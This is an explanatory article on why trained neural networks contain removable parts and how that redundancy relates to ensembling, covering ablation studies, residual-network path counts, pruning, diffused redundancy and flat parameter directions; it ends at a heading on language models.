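# Redundancy in trained neural networks and its relation to ensembling

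## What counts as redundancy and what counts as an ensemble

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output by passing numbers through many small computing units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between these units. After training, a researcher can often delete some units with little change in the network's performance. Redundancy is the presence of parts whose removal has little effect on a stated measure of performance. Ablation means removing a part or replacing its output with zero or an average value, usually without retraining the network.

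An ensemble averages or takes a vote over the outputs of several models trained to do the same task. Ensembles tend to outperform their typical member, so people sometimes describe a redundant network as an ensemble within a single model. That description combines three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false: that a part can be removed without much harm, that it duplicates another part, and that averaging over such parts reduces error.

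### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer. A layer's width is the number of neurons in it, and a network's depth is the number of layers.

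Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each position (a word or word fragment) in the text. An attention head moves information between positions. It scores how relevant the other positions are to the current one and brings over a weighted mix of their information. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, followed by a block of ordinary neurons.

Transformers and many image networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. After L layers, the state of the network is the sum x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L, where x₀ is the starting state and f_k is what layer k contributed. If a researcher deletes layer k, f_k drops out of the sum and the other layers still contribute their terms. The terms from later layers may change, though, because those layers now receive a sum without f_k.

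The network uses the final state to compute a logit for each possible answer, a raw score that a last step converts into a probability. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If answer A's logit exceeds answer B's by z, the network gives odds of e^z to 1 for A over B. Apart from a rescaling that many networks apply at the end, logits are weighted sums of the final state, so each term in the sum adds its own amount to each logit. A circuit, which is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, can also add its own amount.

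### Four reasons why a part may be removable

A part of a network may be removable simply because it is unused capacity, rather than a backup for another part. If a rectified neuron's weighted sum is negative for every input, the neuron always outputs zero, and deleting it changes nothing. The same is true of a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero.

Duplication means that several parts carry the same information, differing at most by noise. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, a conceptual paper on motor control, take an example from a review of biological networks. A neuron receives four inputs, each strong enough to make it fire on its own. If one input is silenced, the neuron still fires because the other three carry the same information.

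In other cases, a structurally different part can do the same job. Biologists call this degeneracy, which Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a review of the immune system, contrasts a boat that has two engines, which are duplicates, with a boat that has sails and oars, which are different ways of moving. Similarly, a language model might have one circuit that recalls the capital of France from training and another that copies the name from earlier in the text. Either would work if the text has already mentioned Paris, but only recall would work if it hasn't.

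Finally, the measure of performance may be too coarse to detect the loss. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and the right one leads by a logit of 3, made up of 2 from part A, 2 from part B and −1 from everything else. The network gives the right answer a probability of 95%. Removing A cuts the lead to 1 and the probability to 73%. Accuracy doesn't change, because it only counts whether the top answer is right, but cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Removing B as well makes the lead −1, so the network gets the answer wrong. A and B contribute separately to the sum, and neither makes up for the loss of the other. They look like backups for each other if we measure only accuracy, because removing either one leaves the answer right and removing both makes it wrong.

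Fields use "redundancy" differently. *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1999) distinguishes degeneracy from redundancy because structurally different elements may produce different outputs in different contexts. In that tradition, "redundancy" means only duplication. Machine learning researchers mostly use it for anything removable, which includes all four cases.

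Paclet and Duprat argue that behaviour under a single set of conditions cannot distinguish duplicates from degenerate parts, because both give the same output there. They ask researchers to find several solutions that produce the same behaviour, describe how each works inside, and test them in conditions they were not selected for. Their best example comes from the crab's stomach, where two neural circuits that behave alike at baseline respond differently to one disturbance but indistinguishably to another, so they cannot be exact copies. It is reasonable to ask for the same evidence in artificial networks, where a researcher can read every internal value and undo every ablation.

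Whether parts count as "structurally different" still depends on how finely one describes the system. In the review that Paclet and Duprat discuss, the four inputs become "degenerate" once each is too weak to fire the neuron alone and only certain combinations can fire it. Only the connection weights have changed, so someone who left them out would still call the inputs duplicates.

Tononi and colleagues proposed to settle such cases by measuring information. They inject noise into one group of elements at a time, so that any resulting change in the output must come from that group, and measure how much information the group's state gives about the output. They define redundancy as the sum of the information the elements give singly, minus the information they give together. If each of two parts alone gives one bit and the pair still gives one bit, the redundancy is 1. If the pair gives two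 bits, it is 0. If the output depends on whether two bits differ, neither bit alone gives any information about it, but the pair determines it, so the redundancy is −1. In the last two cases the parts are complementary, because each supplies something the other lacks. Paclet and Duprat point out that the measure subtracts complementarity from overlap, so a score of zero may mean that a good deal of both is present.

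### What happens when a neuron is copied

Adding an exact copy of a neuron can make a network wider without changing its accuracy. A neuron with output h and outgoing weight v contributes vh to the next layer. A second neuron with the same incoming weights also outputs h. If both outgoing weights are set to v/2, the pair contributes (v/2)h + (v/2)h = vh, the same as the original neuron alone. For example, if h = 3 and v = 0.8, the original neuron contributes 2.4, and each neuron in the pair contributes 1.2. The wider network therefore produces the same outputs and makes the same errors.

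Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, used this operation to turn a trained network into a larger one without losing what the smaller one had learned. They copied randomly chosen units, divided the outgoing weights by the number of copies, and continued training. Identical units receive identical updates and so stay identical, so they recommend adding a little noise to the copies unless the training method already has randomness that makes them diverge. In one experiment, they started from an image network with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers and widened it to standard size. It reached the same final accuracy as a standard network trained from scratch, in less time. The accuracy gained from the extra width came from the training after the copying. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes the same splitting for language models,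 also with a little noise added to the copies.

Duplicates are not always safe to remove, either. Deleting one of the two half-weight copies cuts the contribution from 2.4 to 1.2, which may hurt performance. The deletion is safe only if the surviving weight is doubled or if the next stage responds to 1.2 as it does to 2.4, like the biological neuron with four sufficient inputs. An ablation study without retraining can therefore miss duplicates.

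Halving is also only one choice among many. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) proves that copies may split the outgoing weight in any way at all, since they carry the same activation and only the total reaches the next layer. In the example, weights of 0.7 and 0.1 would serve as well as 0.4 and 0.4. Raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount is a flat direction, a change to the parameters that leaves the output alone. (Some machine learning papers call this "degeneracy" too, but it has nothing to do with sails and oars.)

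Deleting weights one at a time can miss the redundancy in flat directions, because neither 0.4 looks dispensable even though one number could replace both. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) found a gap of this kind in trained networks. It counted the directions in parameter space needed to recover a network's behaviour, and compared that count with the degrees of freedom left by three one-shot pruning methods, which delete weights in a single pass. When the directions were ordered so that the fewest were needed, all three methods kept more degrees of freedom than necessary at every width. In that sense, a count of removable weights or neurons is closer to a lower bound on spare capacity.

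### Why averaging helps

Averaging needs something that exact copies lack, which is errors that partly cancel. Take M estimates of the same quantity, each with variance s², and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of their sum has M terms of s² and M(M − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the mean:

s²(r + (1 − r)/M)

The second term shrinks as M grows and the first does not. With s² = 1 the formula gives:

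| Number of estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| M = 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| M = 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |

Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the variance to a tenth of a single estimate's. At a correlation of r = 0.5, ten estimates cut it only to 0.55 of the original, and a hundred to 0.505. At r = 1 the estimates are copies, and averaging them gains nothing. Deep ensembles, whose member networks are trained separately, rely on different random starting weights to keep r below 1. Averaging also helps when copies each carry independent noise, as in the groups of neurons that Doimo and colleagues call clones, but it reduces only the noise. It does not remove a systematic error that all the estimates share, however large M is, because the formula covers only their variance.

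In the same example, a single ablation does little to distinguish independent estimates from copies. Removing one of ten independent estimates raises the variance of the average from 0.1 to 0.11, which an experimenter could easily overlook, and removing one of ten copies changes nothing, so both systems look redundant. The difference becomes obvious only after more removals, and with one estimate left, the first system has ten times its original variance while the second is unchanged.

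Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, put the point in terms of error on a particular input. If f̄ is the average of the members' predictions f₁ to f_M and y is the true value, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the ensemble equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the short proof in full. It splits each member's error into the ensemble's error and the member's difference from the ensemble, then squares the sum and averages over the members. The cross term vanishes because the differences average to zero.

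Suppose the true value is 10 and two members predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The ensemble predicts 11, each member lies 3 away from it, and the disagreement is 9, so the ensemble's squared error is 10 − 9 = 1. Now suppose the members predict 12 and 14. Their squared errors are again 4 and 16, but the ensemble predicts 13, the disagreement is only 1, and the ensemble's squared error is 9. Averaging helps much less because both members now err on the same side. The ensemble also does worse than its better member. The identity guarantees only that the ensemble's squared error is no greater than the average of its members' squared errors.

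With identical members the disagreement is zero, and Krogh and Vedelsby remark that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. But increasing disagreement can make the individual members less accurate. They trained five small networks to approximate a square wave from 200 examples and tried withholding a different 40 from each, so that the networks would differ more. The ensemble's error was about the same as when every network saw all 200, so the members' poorer training seems to have cancelled out any gain from the extra disagreement. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, found a similar trade-off in networks that recognise handwritten digits. Ensembles of networks with 20 hidden neurons were more diverse than ensembles of networks with 100, but the larger networks made the better ensemble because each was more accurate.

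Diversity is the degree to which an ensemble's members make different errors, and one can look for it by removing members. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) removes models from a team of AI forecasters and checks how much worse the next-best team does. If performance drops a lot without a model, that model contributed a disproportionate share of the disagreement. An ensemble member that can be replaced without hurting performance adds little, whereas someone looking for redundancy in order to shrink a network hopes to find parts that are this dispensable.

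The identity also holds only for squared error with an ordinary average, though Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite it as the reason why all ensembles work. They derive a counterpart for cross-entropy when the members are combined by a normalised geometric mean of their probabilities, which for neural networks is the same as averaging logits. For example, two members that assign the right answer probabilities of 80% and 50% have losses of 0.22 and 0.69, or 0.46 on average. Averaging their logits gives a probability of 67% and a loss of 0.41, and the difference of 0.05 is again a measure of disagreement. Wood and colleagues prove that no such label-free measure exists for right-or-wrong scoring, where voting can reduce accuracy. If each of three independent members has a 40% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

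### Parallel circuits and the addition of logits

The nearest thing to an ensemble inside a single network is a set of circuits that work in parallel and add their logits. For example, an image network that tells cats from dogs might have one circuit that responds to ear shape and another that responds to the coat. Each circuit raises or lowers the logit for "cat", and the network's answer depends on the total.

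Adding the evidence from the two clues is correct if they are independent once we know whether the animal is a cat or a dog. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "cat" after seeing both clues are then the prior odds multiplied by each clue's likelihood ratio (how much more probable the clue is for a cat than for a dog), and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If cats and dogs are equally common and each clue favours "cat" by 2 to 1, the two together favour it by 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Ten such clues would favour it by 1,024 to 1.

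If the second circuit repeats the first, the correct odds remain 2 to 1, or 67%. A network that added the two logits at full strength would still assign 80%, which is more confidence than the evidence supports. Training on cross-entropy penalises this overconfidence, and one remedy is for each circuit to carry half the logit, just as the copied neuron's weight was halved. If the circuits partly overlap, for example because the same odd lighting causes errors in both, the second adds some evidence, but less than an independent circuit would. Knowing that two circuits add their logits is therefore not enough to tell how much evidence the second one provides. To find out, a researcher has to record each circuit's contribution on many inputs with the same right answer and check whether the two tend to err on the same inputs.

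An ensemble averages its members' logits rather than adding them. Averaging is appropriate when members make noisy estimates of the same thing, while adding is appropriate for complementary parts. If ten members each contribute separate evidence favoring an answer 2 to 1, averaging still gives odds of 2 to 1, which badly understates their combined evidence. The sum is the average multiplied by the number of parts, so both methods give the same top answer but with different confidence.

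Each member of a separately trained ensemble also has to learn the whole task, whereas the circuits in a single network are trained together to reduce the error of their combined output. A circuit may therefore do nothing except correct another circuit's mistakes, and on its own it could perform worse than guessing. When an earlier part of a network is removed, later parts may also change their output and partly compensate without any retraining, which researchers call self-repair. Removing one model from a separately trained ensemble does not change the other models' predictions.

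## Removing units, layers and weights from image networks

In a residual network, deleting a layer takes one term out of a sum, and the later layers still receive all the others. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured the damage. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network's layers formed 54 blocks, each with its own residual connection. After training, they deleted one block at a time, without retraining, and recorded the error on test images.

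Deletion made a noticeable difference only for the few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image, and even there the harm was modest. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without residual connections, raised the error to about 90%, which is chance level with ten classes. Each layer in VGG receives only the output of the layer before it, so after a deletion the next layer receives a kind of input that never occurred in training, whereas in the residual network it receives the usual sum with one term missing. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, gave similar results.

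Veit and colleagues then deleted blocks at random, and the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. It was around 20% with ten of the 54 blocks gone, against about 6% for the intact network, and performance dropped severely with twenty gone. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly, so a block can do something useful even at a depth where it was never trained. They took the smoothness as a sign that the network behaves like an ensemble, which also gets worse gradually as it loses members.

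### Counting paths

The ensemble reading rests on a count of the routes through the network. With three blocks, the states are

x₁ = x₀ + f₁(x₀)
x₂ = x₁ + f₂(x₁)
x₃ = x₂ + f₃(x₂)

The signal can go through each block's function f or skip it along the residual connection. A path is one complete set of these choices, such as going through f₁, skipping f₂ and going through f₃. Three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and n blocks give 2ⁿ. Deleting a block leaves only the skip connection there, which halves the number of paths to 2ⁿ⁻¹.

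The paths are easiest to see if the three blocks just multiply their inputs by numbers a, b and c. The output is then (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c)x₀, which expands to (1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc)x₀, with one term for each of the eight paths. Deleting the middle block sets b to zero and leaves the four terms 1 + a + c + ac.

A network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths, or about 18 quadrillion. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴, about 18 trillion. (Veit and colleagues put this at roughly a millionth of the original number, but 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so it is about a thousandth.)

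More than 95% of these paths go through between 19 and 35 blocks, because the number of paths through exactly k blocks is the number of ways to choose k from 54, which peaks at k = 27. But long paths hardly affect training. Training adjusts weights according to the gradient, which measures how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. Veit and colleagues sampled single paths of each length and found that the gradient reaching the input shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in the path. After multiplying by the number of paths of each length, they concluded that almost all of the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

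To test whether the long paths were needed, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that most of the paths in use were about as long as the effective ones. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the ordinary network's 6.10%.

Short paths are also more likely to survive a deletion, because they go through fewer blocks. Veit and colleagues give a formula for the proportion of paths that remain, which for 54 blocks works out as follows:

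| Blocks on the path | 1 block deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |

In their view, this is why the network copes with a few deletions and fails after twenty.

### Are the paths members of an ensemble?

The main objection is that the paths share their weights. All 18 quadrillion paths come from the same 54 blocks, and each block lies on half of them, so a mistake in the first block affects half of the paths. There is little reason to expect the paths' errors to be independent.

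The paths also don't have separate outputs. In the multiplying example each path supplies its own term, but real blocks are non-linear, and f₃ receives the whole of x₂ at once. For instance, a rectified neuron gives 2 for an input of 2 and 0 for an input of −3. If both arrive together, it receives −1 and gives 0, whereas its separate responses add up to 2. The network adds up the starting state and 54 contributions, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

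The deletion results count against reading a residual network literally as an ensemble of paths. Under the variance formula for averages, an ensemble with trillions of independent members could lose 999 in every 1,000 with no visible difference, because it already has all the benefit averaging can give. This holds even if only paths through 5 to 17 blocks are counted, since ten deletions cut these from about 82 trillion to about 1.5 trillion. Yet those deletions more than tripled the error. The damage must come from losing what the missing blocks contributed and from altering the inputs to the remaining ones, rather than from having too few paths to average. Veit and colleagues themselves write that residual networks are "not strict ensembles", and claim more carefully that the paths do not depend strongly on each other.

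Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, offer a different explanation. They argue that a layer can work inside so many subnetworks because its input doesn't change very much between them. On their account, the first block at a given resolution makes a rough estimate of each feature, and the later blocks at that resolution refine the same features. If a block is missing, the next one receives a rougher version of its usual input. This also fits the swapping experiment, which exchanged only blocks with matching dimensions, and it explains why the blocks that change the resolution matter more.

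One experiment used 5,000 images to test whether the blocks of a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet refine a shared estimate. If they do, the difference between a feature's current value and the value it is converging on should average zero, and the spread of that difference should shrink from block to block. Both predictions held in the first three of the network's four stages, but the last stage tended to underestimate the features.

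Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made the idea of refinement more precise. Let h be the state before a block, F what the block adds, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to h. If F is small, then

loss(h + F) ≈ loss(h) + F · g

so the block lowers the loss when F points against the gradient. On CIFAR-10 they found that F did point against the gradient on average in every block, and most strongly in the later ones. They also looked at borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would make the answer right or wrong. The very next block corrected a sizeable share of these.

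A block that corrects the errors of earlier blocks is complementary to them, whereas the members of an averaging ensemble don't receive each other's outputs. Boosting, which Jastrzębski and colleagues mention, is a closer comparison. It trains a series of models, each of which reduces the error left by the sum of its predecessors. If boosting counts as ensembling, a network of such blocks could still be called an ensemble, but its benefit would come from successive correction rather than from independent errors cancelling out.

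Their own deletion experiments show that the effect of removing a block depends heavily on the network's design. In the 110-layer network and in a wide one, no single deletion had a drastic effect. In two other designs, which had fewer layers outside the residual blocks to transform the image, deleting the first few blocks was catastrophic, while deleting most later blocks had little effect. Those early blocks changed the state a great deal, in some cases adding a contribution up to twice as large as the state they received. A residual connection therefore allows a block to be removable but does not guarantee that it is.

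Some researchers defended the ensemble reading. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, built a 14-layer network in which each block adds ten functions in parallel. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, compared with 6.37% for a 110-layer residual network with the same 1.7 million parameters. An 8-layer version with 23 parallel functions did worse, at 7.37%. The 14-layer result is good evidence that most of the depth was unnecessary for that accuracy, but weaker evidence for an ensemble, since the parallel functions were trained together and the comparison doesn't test whether they make different errors. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) also uses the term, but describes a "dynamic ensemble" whose effective capacity changes during training.

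*Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) treats residual blocks as small time steps in the simulation of a continuous process. If so, a network should also keep working after losing a single block, even without any averaging.

### Layers of vision transformers

Recent work has extended layer removal to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, look for layers whose output closely resembles their input, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two. If the input vector has length 10 and a layer adds a change of length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine is 0.995, and the layer is a candidate for removal.

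Deleting 20% of the blocks in DINOv2, a 40-block network, without retraining reduced its ImageNet accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms and let it process 24% more images per second. After moderate pruning, the accuracy of both DINOv2 and SwinV2 on twelve other image collections stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, although these tests involved training a new final classifier for each task. The pattern varied between networks. In DINOv2, for example, deleting entire blocks did less harm than deleting attention or neuron layers individually, perhaps because the two halves of a block rely on each other.

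The cosine picks out layers that do little, which is closer to unused capacity than to duplication. Two layers that each made the same large change would both get low scores, even if one could replace the other. A high score also doesn't prove that a layer is unimportant, since a small change may be enough to change a close decision. An accuracy test is still needed.

Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, come closer to testing whether layers can compensate for the loss of others. They studied three transformers that reconstruct camera positions and three-dimensional scenes from photographs. They deleted every possible run of consecutive layers, 3,018 runs in all, from the part that combines the views, and measured the error against the true geometry. All three networks had a broad early region and a narrower one near the end where deletions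 did little harm. Deletions that spanned the layers between these regions did more harm.

They then deleted two separate runs together. The damage was roughly the sum of the damage from deleting each run alone. If each run could replace the other, deleting either one would have done little damage and deleting both would have done much more. After they removed a run from the early region, the damage from deleting any other run stayed close to its value in the intact network, with a correlation of at least 0.97.

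The error of an average of independent estimates would not grow additively either, at least after large removals. With ten such estimates, each with variance 1, removing four raises the variance of the average from 0.1 to 0.17, and removing another four raises it to 0.5, so the second removal adds about five times as much variance as the first. The additive result suggests that the removable layers make mostly separate small contributions. However, the result is approximate and comes from one family of networks, and an average would also look nearly additive after small removals.

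Zhang and colleagues also replaced deleted layers with a linear map, a weighted sum fitted on 100 scenes. This let them remove up to 44% of the layers in the part of the network they studied while keeping accuracy comparable to the original. If they had deleted layers without replacing them, they would have underestimated how many could be replaced.

### Surplus units in wide networks

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) asked why networks with far more units than they seem to need don't become less accurate. They distinguished prunable units, which can be deleted with little change to the output, from redundant units, whose activity is a weighted sum of the activity of other units in the same layer. This definition of redundancy is narrower than the general one, so "linearly dependent" is a clearer name for these units.

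To measure how prunable a network was, they deleted random sets of units and checked how many test images kept the label the intact network had given them. This is stricter than checking accuracy, because a damaged network can make the same number of mistakes on different images. They estimated what proportion of units they could delete before 20% of the labels changed, and kept the best of three random draws. They did not search for the largest removable set, which would have been impractical, so a well-chosen set could be larger than their estimates.

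To measure linear dependence, they recorded every unit's activity across the test images and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of units that account for most of the variation. If 100 combinations account for 95% of the variation in a layer of 512 units, they would count 412 units as redundant. The remaining 5% may still matter to the task, because a rarely active unit can be decisive for a few images and contribute almost nothing to the total variation.

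Casper and colleagues trained networks at widths from a quarter to four times the usual size. In their ImageNet networks, doubling the width multiplied the number of prunable units by between 3.2 and 3.9 on average, and the number of linearly dependent units by between 1.8 and 2.2. In most of their other experiments, both numbers more than doubled when the width doubled, so these units made up a growing share of the network. The number of other units also grew, but more slowly, so not all of the extra width was surplus.

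In one set of image networks, the size of the random starting weights influenced which kind of redundancy appeared as width grew. Smaller weights led mainly to prunable units, while larger ones led to units whose activities were strongly correlated. Accuracy did not fall as width grew in either case, so testing only for prunable units would have missed much of the redundancy in the networks with larger starting weights.

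They also proved that either kind can occur without the other. Suppose a wide layer contains some useful units and some unrelated ones whose outgoing weights are zero. The unrelated units are prunable, but no combination of other units reproduces them. For the opposite case, suppose we replace the earlier neuron, which had output 3 and outgoing weight 0.8, with two copies whose outgoing weights are 5.4 and −4.6. Together they still contribute 16.2 − 13.8 = 2.4, and one copy's activity predicts the other's perfectly. But neither copy is prunable, because deleting one changes the contribution to 16.2 or −13.8.

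Surplus units alone do not seem to explain why wide networks perform well. Casper and colleagues also trained networks on images with random labels, which a network can only memorise, and the number of surplus units still grew with width. They conclude that such units limit a network's effective complexity but do not guarantee that it will do well on new images.

### Random subsets of a layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tested how much of a layer's information a random subset of its neurons contains. They took a ResNet50, a residual network trained on ImageNet, and used the activity of the 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer to train a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of neuron activities, to sort CIFAR-10 images. A classifier that used a random 20% of the neurons, about 410, came within 5%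 of the accuracy of one that used them all.

Different random choices gave almost the same accuracy, so the information was not concentrated in a few special neurons. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy. The proportion of neurons they could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy depended heavily on the task:

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
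|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

With ResNet50, 10% of the neurons were enough to classify pets, but classifying flowers took 80%. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more neurons. A neuron that looks surplus on CIFAR-10 may therefore carry information that another task needs.

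Their comparison with principal components helps explain why almost any subset works. They compared classifiers trained on k random neurons with classifiers trained on the first k principal components, which are the combinations of neurons that capture the most variation in the layer. The principal components did better when k was below about 20% of the layer's size. Above that, the random neurons did about as well, so they captured roughly as much of the useful variation as k numbers can.

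This can happen without any neuron being a copy of another. Suppose a layer encodes only two quantities, p and q, and its four neurons compute p + q, p − q, 2p + q and p + 3q. Any two neurons are enough to recover both quantities, but a single neuron is not. Every pair carries the same information, so the duplication is between groups of neurons. For Doimo and colleagues to count groups as clones, the errors a group makes in reconstructing the rest of the layer must also look like independent noise.

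Random mixtures of all the neurons did markedly worse than the same number of randomly chosen individual neurons. So something about the individual neurons that training produces must make them useful to sample, since reducing a layer to fewer numbers does not by itself explain the result.

Adversarial training, which exposes a network to images with small changes designed to fool it, produced more diffused redundancy. A random 10% of the neurons in an adversarially trained ResNet50 had a similarity score of over 0.9 with the full layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on a larger version of ImageNet also tended to increase redundancy. Dropout had almost no effect, although it switches off random neurons during training and so might have spread information more widely. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower last layers, the surplus gradually disappeared, and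 a version with eight neurons needed over 90% of them.

Unlike Veit and colleagues, who left the damaged network as it was, Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for every subset of neurons, so their results concern the information available in the neurons. The network's original output stage might do badly with the same 20% of neurons, just as a neuron with half-weight copies can fail when one copy is removed.

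When dropping neurons lowered accuracy, the loss was concentrated in a few classes, so a subset of neurons with adequate average accuracy may still be poor at recognising particular kinds of image.

### Weights and directions

Weight pruning removes individual connections rather than whole units. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. Another, Optimal Brain Damage, uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how much each deletion would increase the loss, so it can keep a small weight if the output is very sensitive to it. Engineers usually retrain the network afterwards, which often lets them remove far more weights. But the remaining weights can change during retraining to compensate for the deleted ones, so the final size doesn't show how much of the original network was unused.

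Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, as Casper and colleagues summarise it, is that certain trained networks contain a sparse subnetwork that is crucial to their performance because its random starting weights happened to suit the task. A wider network contains more candidate subnetworks, or "tickets", so it is more likely to include one with suitable starting weights. Width would then have a benefit unrelated to averaging, since the network needs only one good subnetwork. Casper and colleagues point out that the hypothesis doesn't explain why all the other weights do no harm.

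*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* counts directions in parameter space instead of weights. It measures how much a change in a trained network's parameters alters the outputs on a set of sample inputs. For a small parameter change δ, the average squared change in the outputs is proportional to δᵀHδ, where the matrix H describes how sensitive the outputs are in each direction. A small step alters the outputs most along the eigenvectors of H with large eigenvalues, and barely alters them along those with eigenvalues near zero, which are called flat directions.

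The next step rebuilds the network from a reference point, either all zeros or the starting weights, by restoring only the part of the trained parameters that lies along the k most sensitive directions. The recovery rank is the smallest k for which the rebuilt network reaches a chosen level of performance. If this rank grows more slowly than the number of parameters, many of the added parameters are not needed for that performance.

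The clearest result comes from an experiment in which small student networks learned to imitate a small teacher network. The teacher had ten hidden neurons, so the researchers knew roughly how much there was to learn. The students had between 3 and 20, and each extra neuron added 21 parameters (ten incoming weights, ten outgoing weights and a constant). The recovery rank rose by 10.8 directions per added neuron up to the teacher's width, and by only 1.7 after that. When the researchers estimated from the data where the slowdown began, they got 9.5 neurons, with a 90% interval from 8.6 to 11.3.

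The slowdown depends on how closely the performance must be reproduced. At very tight tolerances, the rank kept growing beyond ten neurons because many directions with tiny effects began to count. So "1.7 directions per neuron" describes approximate recovery, and it doesn't mean that almost everything in the extra neurons had no effect.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the recovery rank kept growing with network size. In networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 160 neurons each, it rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, though it remained a small fraction of that number. Test accuracy improved only from 95.3% to 96.9%, so the extra width seems to have added directions that affect the outputs without adding much accuracy. The researchers trained only one network at each width and set accuracy targets of at most 92% for the rebuilt networks, which is about what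 a linear classifier achieves. It is therefore unclear whether the result holds for larger networks or higher targets.

In the teacher-student experiment, the number of parameters that pruning kept continued to grow after the growth in recovery rank had slowed. One reason is that pruning can delete only individual weights or neurons, whereas a sensitive direction usually combines many weights, as with the earlier neuron and its half-weight copy.

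Another reason is that one-shot pruning doesn't adjust the remaining weights to compensate. The researchers therefore recalculated the best output weights after each deletion, which for the copied neuron would mean doubling the output weight of the remaining copy. With this correction, the number of parameters kept when removing whole neurons stopped growing with width, much as the recovery rank had. All three pruning methods still kept more parameters than the smallest number of directions needed, and the number kept by the two that removed individual weights continued to grow. The lack of adjustment therefore explained part of the apparent limitation of neurons as units.

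Using fewer directions doesn't necessarily make the file smaller. Each direction is a list of numbers as long as the full set of parameters, so storing the directions directly would take far more space than storing the network. The count also depends on which weights are used to represent the same function. For example, doubling a rectified neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, but it can change the recovery rank.

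### What removal cannot show about averaging

A deletion experiment measures only the damaged network's errors. Testing whether averaging over surplus parts reduces error would also require measuring each part's errors on its own. One could do this with the layer Nanda and colleagues studied by dividing its 2,048 neurons into ten random groups of about 205, training a separate classifier on each group, and comparing the classifiers' mistakes image by image. If all ten failed on the same images, averaging their outputs would reduce error only slightly, even if one group could easily replace another.

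In the ordinary ResNet50, two random subsets of 20% of the neurons had a similarity of about 0.8. This doesn't establish whether averaging the ten classifiers would help, because the score compares how the subsets represent images in general, while the gain from averaging depends on which images the classifiers get wrong. Even a clear gain would only show that a researcher can build a useful ensemble from the layer, because the ten classifiers would be new. The original network has one output stage, trained on all 2,048 neurons at once, and it may use them quite differently.

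## Removing heads and layers from language models

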